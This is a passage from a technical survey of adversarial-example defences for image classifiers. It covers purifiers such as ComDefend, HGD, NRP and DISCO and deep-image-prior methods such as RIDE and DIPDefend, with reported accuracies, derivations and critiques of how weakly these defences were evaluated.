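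BIM, a close relative of PGD, is the only attack in the table that takes many steps and continues after the label has changed, and it lowered accuracy by far the most. At a budget of 8, accuracy was 41% with ComDefend and 46% with PixelDefend. The gap was larger on Fashion-MNIST, at 70% for ComDefend and 85% for PixelDefend.

In the experiments Jia and colleagues describe, none of these attacks was computed through the compressor; ComDefend received adversarial images that had already been made. The rounding step has no usable gradient, so an adaptive attacker would need something like BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues had published nine months earlier. The 41% is therefore a result against an attacker who doesn't know about ComDefend, and a better-informed attacker could only lower it.

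*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested ComDefend against an attacker who knew less about the classifier. The attacker trained a separate network on CIFAR-10, attacked that network, and sent the resulting images to the real system. The undefended classifier got 44.3% of the FGSM images right, and ComDefend raised this to 52.1%. Against a momentum version of iterative FGSM, which tends to transfer better between networks, ComDefend lowered accuracy from 38.4% to 36.4%. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by about four points.

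Mahmood and colleagues then let the attacker query the defended system and train the copy on its outputs. ComDefend still performed about the same as no defence on CIFAR-10, and improved accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by an average of 8.8 points. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that this small gain may come simply from the extra layers, since perturbations transfer less well to more complex networks. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that compression removes perturbations in general. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original claim that ComDefend is consistently effective.

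### HGD and the trouble with removing noise

The denoiser that Jia and colleagues used as their main baseline on ImageNet was trained on adversarial images, unlike ComDefend. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) started with 30,000 clean ImageNet images, 30 per class. They ran FGSM and iterative FGSM against three classifiers, separately and together, to produce 210,000 adversarial images with perturbation budgets between 1 and 16.

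Liao and colleagues' first denoiser was trained to match the clean image pixel by pixel. For attacks on the protected classifier at a budget of 16, it reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, but accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. The group traced the remaining error through the classifier and found that, unlike random noise, it grew from layer to layer until, near the output, it was almost as large as the error from the original attack.

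They therefore stopped comparing pixels and compared the classifier's responses instead. If f(x) is the list of raw class scores for image x, and D is the denoiser, the new loss is

‖f(D(x′)) − f(x)‖₁

where x′ is the attacked version of x. The denoiser now has to restore the classifier's scores, whatever happens to the pixels. This is the high-level guidance in HGD's name. Accuracy at a budget of 16 rose to 69.2%, and clean accuracy fell by only half a point, from 76.7% to 76.2%.

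The pixel denoiser had raised the PSNR without restoring the correct label. HGD restored the label even though it lowered the PSNR, leaving its outputs further from the clean images, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images were. HGD removes part of the perturbation and also adds one of its own, which pushes the classifier back towards the right answer.

HGD also seemed to generalise. When Liao and colleagues trained it on 750 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250, it kept 65.7% accuracy at the largest perturbation budget. A version trained with one classifier protected a second classifier almost as well as a version trained for the second. A system built on HGD won a 2017 competition in which 107 teams defended against attacks submitted by other contestants.

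The HGD paper calls some of its attacks white-box, but a footnote describes them as "oblivious", meaning that the attacker does not know about the defence. Athalye and Carlini tested HGD against an attacker who knew both the denoiser and the classifier. Because HGD is differentiable and has no randomness, they needed neither BPDA nor EOT, and ran standard PGD through the denoiser and classifier together with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy fell to 0%, and every image received the wrong label they had chosen for it. HGD was no harder to attack directly for having generalised to new classes, new classifiers and dozens of unfamiliar attacks.

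The comparison between the two purifiers on ImageNet depends strongly on the attack. With a ResNet-101 classifier at a budget of 8, Jia and colleagues reported:

| Attack | No defence | HGD | ComDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 54% | 67% |
| FGSM | 3% | 51% | 56% |
| BIM | 0% | 36% | 12% |
| DeepFool | 1% | 52% | 53% |
| C&W | 0% | 51% | 54% |

ComDefend was slightly ahead of HGD on three attacks and far behind it on BIM. HGD had been trained on iterative attacks like BIM, which probably helped. But HGD lowered clean accuracy by 22 points in this table, which is suspiciously large compared with the drops in Liao and colleagues' own tests, half a point on Inception v3 and about one point on a ResNet not used in its training. Jia and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have run HGD in conditions it wasn't trained for, in which case ComDefend's lead on the other attacks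 is weak evidence that it is the better defence.

When testing ComDefend on three more classifiers, Jia and colleagues lowered the perturbation limit for iterative FGSM to 3 and 5, explaining that people can see the noise at 8 and above. They kept 8 and 16 for the other attacks. These tests therefore left out the combination of attack and limit at which ComDefend had done worst.

### Why a learned corrector can fail on new images

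ComDefend reports that both of its networks were trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so its ImageNet results might seem to test dataset shift.

Describe one feature of an image, such as the contrast of a particular stripe pattern, by a single number s. In the training images, s follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The corrector doesn't see s but y = s + n, where n is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The estimate with the smallest mean squared error is

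ŝ = y · 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8y

The corrector shrinks every observation towards the training average, because an unusually large value is more likely than not to have been inflated by noise. Its error is

ŝ − s = 0.8(s + n) − s = 0.8n − 0.2s

and the mean of the squared error is

0.64 · 0.25 + 0.04 · E[s²] = 0.16 + 0.04 · E[s²]

where E[s²] is the average of s². On images like the training images, E[s²] is 1 and the error is 0.20. Leaving the input alone would give 0.25, so the corrector helps.

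On a dataset in which s has mean 3 and variance 1, E[s²] is 3² + 1 = 10, and the same corrector leaves an error of 0.16 + 0.40 = 0.56, more than double the uncorrected error. If the variance stays at 1, the corrector increases the error once the mean is more than about 1.1 away from the training mean.

Adversarial perturbations are not Gaussian. An attacker chooses n to suit the image and the classifier, so 0.8y is no longer the best estimate and the averages above don't apply. But the error is still 0.8n − 0.2s for any n. The corrector leaves 80% of the perturbation in place, whatever dataset the image comes from, and adds a distortion of 0.2s that doesn't depend on the attack, so it distorts clean images too. With n = 0, the mean squared error is 0.04 on the training distribution and 0.40 on the shifted one. In this simple model, dataset shift makes the corrector damage the picture more,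 but the corrector still reduces the perturbation by the same proportion. A deep network could also fail in other ways, for instance by treating an unfamiliar texture as noise or a perturbation as texture.

ComDefend's figures are consistent with correctors doing more harm on datasets they weren't trained on. It lowered clean accuracy by one point on CIFAR-10 and by 9 to 14 points on ImageNet, depending on the classifier. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, some of them very similar, so the same distortion would probably do more harm there even without a dataset shift. ComDefend did not lower accuracy on clean Fashion-MNIST images, which look nothing like CIFAR-10, but it may have been trained on Fashion-MNIST for that test. Mahmood and colleagues found that the released code came with separately trained networks for the two datasets. It is therefore unclear whether any of ComDefend's published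 results tested it on a dataset it hadn't been trained on, and if so, which ones. Later papers compared it with DIPDefend and transferred other purifiers from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100.

### Super-resolution and the neural representation purifier

Two other defences used one dataset for training and another for testing from the start. In *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) used EDSR, an existing network that enlarges photographs and fills in plausible fine detail. EDSR was trained on DIV2K, a collection of high-resolution photographs, and they applied it to ImageNet without further training.

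The defence first splits the image into wavelet coefficients, which measure how much detail it contains at different scales and positions. It then shrinks every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, setting those smaller than that amount to zero. Real photographs have a few large coefficients and many tiny ones, so this mostly affects the noise. EDSR then doubles the resolution of the result.

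Mustafa and colleagues tested the defence on 5,000 ImageNet images that the classifier had identified correctly without an attack. With the defence, Inception v3 was 97.0% accurate on clean images, 96.0% under C&W and 95.9% under the momentum version of iterative FGSM. Accuracy fell to 31.7% under another momentum attack, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. None of these attackers knew about the defence. But a perturbation that works across many resized versions of an image is more likely to survive being enlarged than those from the earlier attacks, which were easily disturbed by a change of scale.

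Adding a large network also gives an attacker something new to exploit. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) attacked EDSR itself at a budget of 8/255 and reduced the PSNR of its output to 16.1 dB, a typical error of about 40 brightness levels. Mustafa and colleagues generated all their attacks on undefended classifiers, so their accuracy figures don't reflect this weakness.

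Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, trained their neural representation purifier (NRP) on attacked images, as Liao and colleagues had done, but without using class labels or the classifier to be protected. Their training attack uses a fixed image network called VGG and looks for the perturbation that changes its internal features most:

maximise ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

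where F(x) is the output of one of VGG's middle layers. The purifier P then learns to undo the change by minimising a weighted sum of three losses. The feature loss, ‖F(P(x′)) − F(x)‖, has by far the largest weight. A pixel loss keeps the output close to the clean image, and an adversarial loss, from a second network that tries to tell purified images from clean ones, restores texture. There is no direct connection from input to output, because it could carry the perturbation past the purifier.

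NRP was trained on 25,000 images from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, but protected classifiers trained on ImageNet. The hardest attack in the main comparison was built on several classifiers and designed to transfer to others, with a perturbation budget of 16. It succeeded on 82.6% of images protected by HGD, 79.8% with total variation minimisation and 31.9% with NRP. NRP also protected an object detector not used in its training. On attacked images, it raised the detector's mean average precision from 8.1 to 50.3, close to the 54.4 on purified clean images.

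Naseer and colleagues tested NRP against an attacker who knows about it. This attacker had the training data and method but not the purifier itself, so they trained a similar purifier and ran BPDA through that. The attacks succeeded on at most 29.7% of images. This test is more demanding than one with an attacker unaware of the defence, but it keeps the purifier's weights secret, and an adaptive attacker is usually assumed to have them. NRP is a differentiable network like HGD, so an attacker with the weights could run PGD straight through it, as in the test that broke HGD.

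### DISCO and local structure

The calculation above suggests that learned correctors would be less sensitive to dataset shift if they learned only features whose distribution changes little between datasets. Whole objects differ greatly, but edges, corners and smooth patches occur in almost every photograph. DISCO, the purifier of Ho and Vasconcelos, applies this idea.

An encoder with 15 blocks of convolutional layers turns the attacked image into 64 numbers per pixel. A small network then predicts each output pixel's clean colour from the numbers for the surrounding 3×3 neighbourhood and the pixel's position and size. Because it can do this at any position, the output can be any size. Training minimises the average absolute difference between the output and the clean image, using 50,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. The whole purifier has 1.6 million parameters, far fewer than most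 classifiers.

How local DISCO is, however, depends on the size of the image. Each pair of convolutional layers brings in information from further away. If DISCO uses 3×3 filters throughout, as EDSR does, its 30 layers let an output pixel depend on an area about 60 pixels wide, which is a small part of an ImageNet photograph but wider than a whole CIFAR-10 image.

DISCO kept 85.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a defence-unaware AutoAttack at 8/255, and 89.3% on clean images. Ho and Vasconcelos report a gain of 17 points over earlier defences, though their appendix lists an adversarially trained model at 71.3%, which would make the gain 14 points. The comparison is unfair to adversarial training because AutoAttack had full access to the adversarially trained models but attacked only the classifier behind DISCO's purifier.

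Ho and Vasconcelos also ran BPDA, which reduced the accuracy of a single DISCO to about 47%. Passing the image through five copies in sequence raised this to 57.8%. But BPDA only approximates gradients, and DISCO's can be computed exactly. They argue that attacking a longer chain takes more resources, since the attacker needs memory for every copy. By their own measure, though, five copies add only enough memory for 8 million parameters.

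DISCO was less consistent against unfamiliar attacks. When it was trained on PGD images, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 74.5% under PGD, 50.4% under FGSM and 44.1% under a momentum attack. All three attacks were made without knowledge of the defence.

Ho and Vasconcelos tested DISCO across datasets, which few others had done. They trained it on a different dataset and used it to protect a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attack was again AutoAttack, run without taking the defence into account.

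| Training images | Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 89.3% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 84.1% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 88.9% | 74.3% |

With FGSM as the training attack on both datasets, moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet lowered accuracy under attack by less than three points and raised clean accuracy by almost five. Changing the training attack from PGD to FGSM did more harm than changing the dataset. This is good evidence that a learned corrector can still work on a new set of photographs.

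In the CIFAR-100 row, however, accuracy is two points higher on attacked images than on clean ones. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. DISCO may do worse on clean images because it was trained on attacked ones. The table therefore shows how well DISCO removes a familiar kind of perturbation from new photographs, but gives little evidence of how hard it is to fool. All three training sets also consist of ordinary colour photographs, so the shifts are mild compared with a move to X-rays or satellite images.

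## The untrained network as an image prior, 2017–2019

A corrector without a training set avoids the problem of input images that differ from its training images. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky showed in *Deep Image Prior* (2017) that a convolutional network can restore a damaged photograph without having seen any other image. They gave the network random weights and trained it on the damaged photograph alone. This method, the deep image prior (DIP), worked well for removing noise, enlarging small pictures and filling in missing regions. By 2019 several groups were trying it against adversarial examples.

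### Fitting one image, starting from noise

The network g_θ turns an input z into an image, and θ stands for its weights. In most of the experiments z is a block of random numbers, as tall and wide as the image and 32 channels deep. The method draws z once and keeps it fixed. Only the weights change, so as to minimise

‖g_θ(z) − x₀‖²

where x₀ is the damaged image. Nothing in this loss asks for a clean picture. Its minimum is x₀ itself, damage included, and the network can get there: it has about two million weights, while a 128×128 colour image has only about 50,000 values. The method works because the output passes close to the clean image on its way to the damaged one, so the user has to stop it early.

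Ulyanov and colleagues showed this by fitting the same network to four targets: a photograph, the photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The loss fell much faster for the first two. They say the network has "high impedance" to noise and low impedance to signal.

On nine standard colour images with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 25 brightness levels, PSNR about 20 dB), the DIP reached 29.2 dB after 1,800 steps. Averaging the last outputs and combining two runs raised this to 31.0 dB. CBM3D, a hand-designed denoiser that also needs no training, reached 31.4 dB.

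An image attacked at 8/255 already has a PSNR of about 30 dB relative to the original. A weaker disturbance allows a longer fit and a better reconstruction, but the DIP is unlikely to bring the attacked image's pixel values much closer to those of the original.

### An internal prior with outside settings

The prior is internal in the sense that no weight is learned from another image. But people chose the network's depth and upsampling method, the learning rate and the number of steps, and kept the choices that worked on the photographs they tried. The choice of architecture has a large effect. On a benchmark of real-world noise, the architecture that Ulyanov and colleagues preferred reached 41.95 dB, compared with 35.05 dB for a U-Net and 31.95 dB for a ResNet. The ten-decibel gap between best and worst corresponds to a tenfold difference in squared error.

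Some settings don't carry over to smaller images. The standard deep image prior (DIP) network halves the resolution five times, which would shrink a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image to a single pixel. So a DIP's settings can still suit one dataset better than another.

### Why natural structure comes first

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, explain the order of fitting with a linear approximation. When the weights θ move only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the output changes almost in proportion:

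g_θ(z) ≈ g_θ₀(z) + J(θ − θ₀)

The matrix J records how much each output value changes when each weight changes. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by ηJᵀ(x₀ − gₜ), where gₜ is the output after t steps and η is the step size, with a factor of 2 absorbed into it. The output therefore changes by J times that:

gₜ₊₁ = gₜ + ηJJᵀ(x₀ − gₜ)

Now write rₜ = x₀ − gₜ for the part of the image that the network has not yet fitted. Subtracting both sides from x₀ gives

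rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηJJᵀ)rₜ

The matrix JJᵀ has a set of patterns, its eigenvectors, that it only rescales. If it multiplies a pattern by λ, each step multiplies the unfitted amount of that pattern by 1 − ηλ, and after t steps the share still unfitted is

(1 − ηλ)^t

Suppose ηλ is 0.05 for the main structure of a picture and 0.001 for an attacker's perturbation. After 100 steps the network has fitted 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, of the structure and only 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, of the perturbation. Stopping here would give an almost clean image. After 3,000 steps it has fitted 95% of the perturbation as well.

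For a simple two-layer network, Heckel and Soltanolkotabi proved that the patterns are close to plain waves, and that λ typically falls quickly as the waves get finer. They trace this to upsampling, in which the network enlarges a coarse grid by interpolating between its values, so changing one weight tends to move neighbouring pixels together. Such changes easily add up to a smooth pattern but largely cancel when the target is a checkerboard. In their experiments, networks with fixed interpolation filters fitted a test image much faster than noise. Networks with only trainable filters had a slight advantage, which disappeared as the researchers added weights.

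Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas random noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. If a picture consists of only the p lowest-frequency waves out of n, stopping the fit at the right time keeps the whole picture and, up to a constant factor, a fraction p/n of the noise energy. This guarantee is for random noise, and if an attacker puts the whole perturbation into those p waves, stopping early removes none of it.

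Two other papers support the general picture. *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (Shi, Mettes and colleagues, 2021) compared the network's output with its target in five frequency bands. In denoising, removing JPEG artefacts and filling gaps, the lowest bands matched soonest and best, and restoration got worse once the network had fitted too much high-frequency noise. The proofs in *Early Stopping of Untrained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) rely on the fact that a sufficiently wide network stays close to the linear problem throughout training.

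The deep image prior's tendency to fit low frequencies first may depend on the network's width. In *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, Chakrabarty and Maji (2019) fitted a one-dimensional signal made of a slow wave and a fast one. Their convolutional network matched the slow wave after 45 steps and the fast wave after 151. A version with fully connected layers fitted both at the same rate, and such networks were also about 7 dB worse at denoising photographs. But a convolutional network widened to 1,280 channels per layer generally fitted the fast wave first.

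### Perturbations that come back early

If the initial output is close to zero, the linear account gives the output after t steps as

gₜ ≈ Σᵢ [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)^t] · ⟨wᵢ, x₀⟩ · wᵢ

where wᵢ is the i-th pattern and ⟨wᵢ, x₀⟩ is how much of it x₀ contains. This is a linear filter, and it treats picture and perturbation alike. In the example above, real detail with ηλ = 0.001 is also only 9.5% restored after 100 steps, which is why early outputs look blurred. A perturbation with ηλ = 0.05 is 99.4% restored. No choice of t can separate a perturbation from genuine structure that has the same λ. ME-Net's low-rank prior had a similar weakness with uniform brightening.

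Chakrabarty and Maji deliberately produced this failure by adding low-frequency noise to two finely textured test pictures, of a woman in a striped scarf and of a baboon. After 20 steps the network had fitted the noise but not the stripes or the fur, and after 500 steps it had fitted everything, without ever outputting the clean picture.

Smoothness only partly explains how an untrained network denoises. In *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters*, Tachella, Tang and Davies (2020) found that plain gradient descent, which the linear account describes, makes a poor denoiser. With random input, a U-Net reached 16.5 dB with plain gradient descent and 28.3 dB with Adam, the optimiser that Ulyanov and colleagues had used. Adam gives each weight its own step size based on recent gradients. Plain gradient descent applies the same blur whatever the picture, whereas Adam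 changes the hidden layers more, and the filter adapts to the image by treating similar patches alike.

In practice, a DIP favours repeated patterns as well as smooth ones. That makes it a better denoiser, but it also gives an attacker more to imitate. The network might reconstruct even a fine-grained perturbation early in training if it followed the image's own texture. The worked example explains why there is usually a good moment to stop training, but its numbers don't describe a real DIP trained with Adam.

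The best step at which to stop also varies from one image to the next, so later defences tried to choose it automatically. In *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025) denoised four ImageNet photographs of cats with the same starting weights, input and optimiser, and found a different best step for each.

### Early outputs as a defence

Kattamis, Adel and Weller (2019), in *Exploring Properties of the Deep Image Prior*, were among the first to study how a classifier responds to these early outputs. They attacked 20 images with FGSM, BIM and a BIM variant that targets the class with the lowest predicted probability. They fitted a DIP to each attacked image and classified its output every 100 steps with a ResNet-18. Confidence in the correct class rose to a peak, then fell as the DIP reproduced the perturbation. The step at which it peaked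 varied with the attack and the perturbation budget.

For a larger test, they took 500 images that ResNet-18 had classified correctly, drawn from 200 ImageNet classes. They used the original DIP architecture and fixed the number of steps in advance.

| Attack and budget | No defence | 500 steps | 750 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 67.5% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| FGSM, 2 | 21.7% | 66.2% | 73.1% | 75.1% |
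| FGSM, 5 | 3.5% | 61.2% | 69.0% | 70.1% |
| FGSM, 10 | 2.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| BIM, 10 | 0.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| Least-likely class, 10 | 1.1% | 64.2% | 73.5% | 78.5% |

Most of the errors under the least-likely-class attack come from the DIP itself. After 1,000 steps, the classifier mislabels a fifth of the unattacked images, and the attack adds only about one percentage point to that. With FGSM at a budget of 10, accuracy rises on clean images but falls on attacked ones between 750 and 1,000 steps, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. The linear account would predict this, since the extra steps restore the perturbation along with useful detail.

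Kattamis and colleagues compared the DIP with the random resizing and padding defence of Xie and colleagues. On the three attacks tested for both, the DIP scored higher each time than the resizing defence, which scored 52–65%. The comparison is weak, though, because Athalye and colleagues had already broken the resizing defence, and Kattamis and colleagues computed their own attacks on the classifier alone.

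Ilyas and colleagues had argued in *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* (2019) that classifiers rely partly on "non-robust" features, patterns that predict the label but that people can't interpret and attackers can easily change. To explain their results, Kattamis and colleagues suggested that early DIP outputs lack these features and keep the robust ones.

To test this, Kattamis and colleagues used two altered versions of CIFAR-10 made by Ilyas and colleagues, one with mainly robust features and one with mainly non-robust ones. They fitted a DIP to images from both, after reducing the encoder from five levels to three to suit the small images. Confidence in the correct class peaked early for the robust images and dipped for the non-robust ones before settling. They call the effect "very subtle". A simpler explanation is also hard to rule out. The same curves could appear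 if non-robust features were mostly fine detail, which a DIP fits late whether or not that detail is robust.

As further support, they pointed out that the DIP lowers clean accuracy and raises accuracy under attack, much as training on robust features does, but many ordinary blurs also have this effect.

### A new defender for each input

Lin, Pfister and Zhang (2019), in *White-Box Adversarial Defense via Self-Supervised Data Estimation*, made a much bolder claim, that fitting a new network to every image would protect against attackers who know the defence. Their method, RIDE, starts from the DIP and changes it to slow down overfitting:

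1. The network receives the attacked image with added Gaussian noise, where a DIP would receive pure noise. The target is the attacked image with different noise added. Since the noise changes at every step, the network can't simply copy it.
2. Some layers use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.
3. After 2,000 steps the method mixes the network's estimate into the target, at 10% estimate to 90% old target, and continues. It does this for five rounds and returns the last estimate.

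The mixing is gentle. In the fifth round, 0.9⁴, or about two thirds, of the target still comes directly from the attacked image.

Lin and colleagues first tested RIDE on 2,000 ImageNet images with an attacker who didn't know about it. A ResNet-50 that had scored 77.5% on the clean images got none of the PGD images right with no defence. It got 47.6% right after RIDE, 30.1% after total variation minimisation and 25.1% after a median filter.

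They then ran BPDA with ten PGD steps and reported 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet, both at a perturbation budget of 0.05, and 98% on MNIST at 0.1. Adversarial training had reached 47% on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget of 0.031. If these figures were correct, RIDE would have been far more robust than every defence known at the time, despite using no training data.

The argument for RIDE's robustness is that its true gradient is hard to compute. An ordinary purifier is a fixed function g(x), which the attacker can differentiate or approximate. RIDE is better written as g(x; ω(x)), where ω(x) is the set of weights the method arrives at for image x. To get the true gradient, the attacker has to know how those weights change with the image. Lin and colleagues call ω a "hidden function" because nobody can write down a formula for it.

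However, an attacker who knows the method can compute ω for any image by running it. The lack of a formula for ω doesn't make it secret in Kerckhoffs' sense, and only makes the gradient computationally demanding. BPDA avoids computing that gradient, and the identity function can still be a useful substitute for RIDE in the backward pass because RIDE's output stays close to its input, as Lin and colleagues confirmed on MNIST.

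Their attack also ran for few steps, and a BPDA attack that short can badly overstate a defence's robustness, as it did for total variation minimisation. RIDE draws random starting weights and fresh noise, but Lin and colleagues describe no averaging over these draws, the technique that later defeated ME-Net. The MNIST result looks especially suspicious because the classifier, even without RIDE, correctly labelled about 98% of the images that BPDA produced against RIDE. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that RIDE blocks the attacker's gradients, but the result is equally consistent with an attack that followed bad gradients and never found the harmful images.

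A better test would have required a lot of computation. RIDE took about 140 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, so ten steps of BPDA would take 23 minutes per image, a hundred steps almost four hours, and a hundred steps each averaged over 40 random draws more than six days. Slow purifiers are therefore easy to overrate, because few evaluators have the computing time to attack them properly.

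### Starting from a trained network

Sutanto and Lee had earlier proposed using a DIP to remove adversarial perturbations. To address the problem of speed, they turned it into a detector in *Real-Time Adversarial Attack Detection with Deep Image Prior* (2020).

They first train a network g_B on clean images to blur its input I without changing the classifier's response, by minimising

‖g_B(I) − G ∗ I‖² + λ · ‖f(g_B(I)) − f(I)‖²

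where G ∗ I is an ordinary Gaussian blur of the image, f gives the classifier's responses and λ sets the balance. When a new image arrives, a DIP starts from the weights of g_B and trains on that image for a few steps, ten for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and only two for larger photographs. The detector then compares the classifier's five strongest responses to the original image with its responses to the reconstruction, and reports an attack if they differ too much.

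Processing a photograph took about 0.11 seconds, compared with 4.35 seconds for a deep image prior (DIP) with random weights. The detector was right about 80% of the time on CIFAR-10, in a test where half the images were attacked, so guessing would score 50%. On MNIST it did no better than other detectors against FGSM and BIM, because the DIP quickly rebuilt the large black-and-white perturbations.

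Sutanto and Lee gained this speed by giving up the purely internal prior. The starting weights come from a dataset, so the method can suffer from dataset shift. The researchers also chose the number of steps and the detection threshold by hand to maximise accuracy, and the best threshold was 98 for the small images and 74 for the photographs. The reported scores may therefore be too optimistic for a new kind of image. They argued that an attacker would struggle to evade a network whose weights change with every input, but left designing such an attack to future work.

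### Adversarial images made by a DIP

All of these defences assume that whatever an untrained network produces early on is unlikely to be adversarial. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019), in *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, gave a reason for doubt by using a DIP to generate attacks. They kept the random input and the untrained network but added a second term to the loss:

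L(g_θ(z), c) + λ · ‖g_θ(z) − x‖²

Here x is a clean photograph, c is a wrong class chosen by the attacker, and L is small when the classifier assigns the output to c. The network therefore learns to produce an image that looks like x but that the classifier classifies as c.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, the DIP attack fooled VGG-19 every time and Inception v3 93% of the time. Its perturbations were also more robust than usual to changes in the image. After JPEG compression at 80% quality, 63% of the DIP images still fooled VGG-19, compared with 7% of the C&W images. After rotations of up to half a degree, the figures were 45% and 5%. Among the attacks tested, only an iterative FGSM with a plainly visible perturbation survived these changes better on VGG-19.

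The comparison with C&W is somewhat unfair, because C&W minimises the size of the perturbation and the DIP attack doesn't. Human viewers rated the DIP's changes as more visible than C&W's in 78% of their answers. But the DIP images were harder to disrupt than DeepFool's under most of the transformations, which Gittings and colleagues attribute to the network's tendency to produce natural-looking texture rather than fine speckle.

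Athalye and colleagues had made a similar objection to Defense-GAN, whose generator can also produce adversarial images. The argument is weaker for a DIP, because an untrained network can generate any image if it trains for long enough, and the defence relies on what it generates early in training. Gittings and colleagues attacked unprotected classifiers, so their results don't show how many of their adversarial images would still fool a classifier after a second DIP had fitted them and stopped early.

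## Choosing when to stop the reconstruction: DIPDefend and its successors, 2020–2022

A defence built on an untrained network has to stop fitting after the network has reproduced the picture but before it reproduces the perturbation. Kattamis and colleagues fixed the number of steps in advance, and Sutanto and Lee tuned it by hand. Dai, Feng and colleagues introduced DIPDefend in 2020 and developed it in a second paper in 2022. It picks a stopping point for each image during fitting.

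### A purifier with no training set

Dai and colleagues criticised purifiers such as ComDefend for relying on priors learned from a large dataset and neglecting the structure of the image they are repairing. A learned prior may fit an attacked image badly if the image's statistics differ from those of the training images. DIPDefend avoids this problem by fitting a new network to each input.

Like Kattamis and colleagues a year earlier, Dai and colleagues held that a DIP first learns mainly robust features and then non-robust ones, including the perturbation. Lee and Yang (2022), in *Performance Improvement of Image-Reconstruction-Based Defense against Adversarial Attack*, add an earlier phase in which the output resembles neither the clean image nor the attacked one. The useful outputs therefore come after this initial noise and before the network reproduces the perturbation.

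The defender has to find this window without seeing the clean image. Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior* that most earlier work on the deep image prior reported the best output of a run, judged against the clean image, and gave users no way to find it themselves.

### The stopping rule

DIPDefend compares each output with the only image it has, the attacked input, and computes the PSNR between them. This rises quickly while the network is fitting large shapes, which contain most of an image's energy, and slowly afterwards. To find the bend in the curve, DIPDefend smooths it. Let pₜ be the PSNR after t steps, sₜ its smoothed value and bₜ an estimate of the trend. Lee and Yang give the rule as

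sₜ = α · pₜ + (1 − α) · (sₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β · (sₜ − sₜ₋₁) + (1 − β) · bₜ₋₁

where α and β are constants between 0 and 1. The fit ends the first time that sₜ is lower than sₜ₋₁.

The raw PSNR doesn't need to have a peak for this to happen. The network is minimising its error relative to the input, and PSNR is the same error on a logarithmic scale, so it tends to go on rising. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and s and b start at zero:

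| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 10.0 | 18.0 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| Smoothed PSNR | 5.0 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 24.5 | 26.7 | 27.1 | 26.5 |

The rule stops at step 7, although the PSNR is still rising. The trend term grew large during the steep early climb and then pushed the smoothed curve above the raw one. While the trend is positive, the smoothed curve can fall only after rising above the raw curve. Its peak is therefore an overshoot, and its timing depends on α and β as well as on the image.

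The defender also can't tell from the PSNR whether the perturbation has returned. For example, an attack that moves every pixel by 8 levels produces a mean squared error of 64, while an output 20 dB from the attacked input has a mean squared error of 650. If the output's other errors are unrelated to the attack, the defender measures the same 20 dB whether the output contains none of the perturbation, and is 20.4 dB from the clean image, or contains all of it, and is 19.6 dB away.

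### How far the rule adapts to each image

Dai and colleagues chose α and β by experiment and used the same values for every image. Lee and Yang tried four combinations on 500 ImageNet images, attacked with FGSM and classified by a ResNet-50. The accuracy figures are for budgets of 2, 8 and 16, and the times are for a budget of 2.

| α, β | Steps if the PSNR were constant | Time per image | Accuracy |
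|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01 | 240 | 24 s | 13.0 / 13.4 / 13.4% |
| 0.01, 0.001 | 530 | 57 s | 38.6 / 38.0 / 34.4% |
| 0.001, 0.01 | 910 | 89 s | 49.2 / 48.2 / 45.8% |
| 0.001, 0.001 | 2,420 | 244 s | 65.4 / 61.8 / 52.2% |

The step counts come from applying the two formulas to an imaginary image whose PSNR is constant from the first step, and are not Lee and Yang's own figures. The rule still stops, even though such a curve has no bend to detect. The measured times rise almost in proportion to these step counts, at about 0.1 seconds per step. This suggests that when DIPDefend stops depends largely on α and β rather than on the shape of the PSNR curve.

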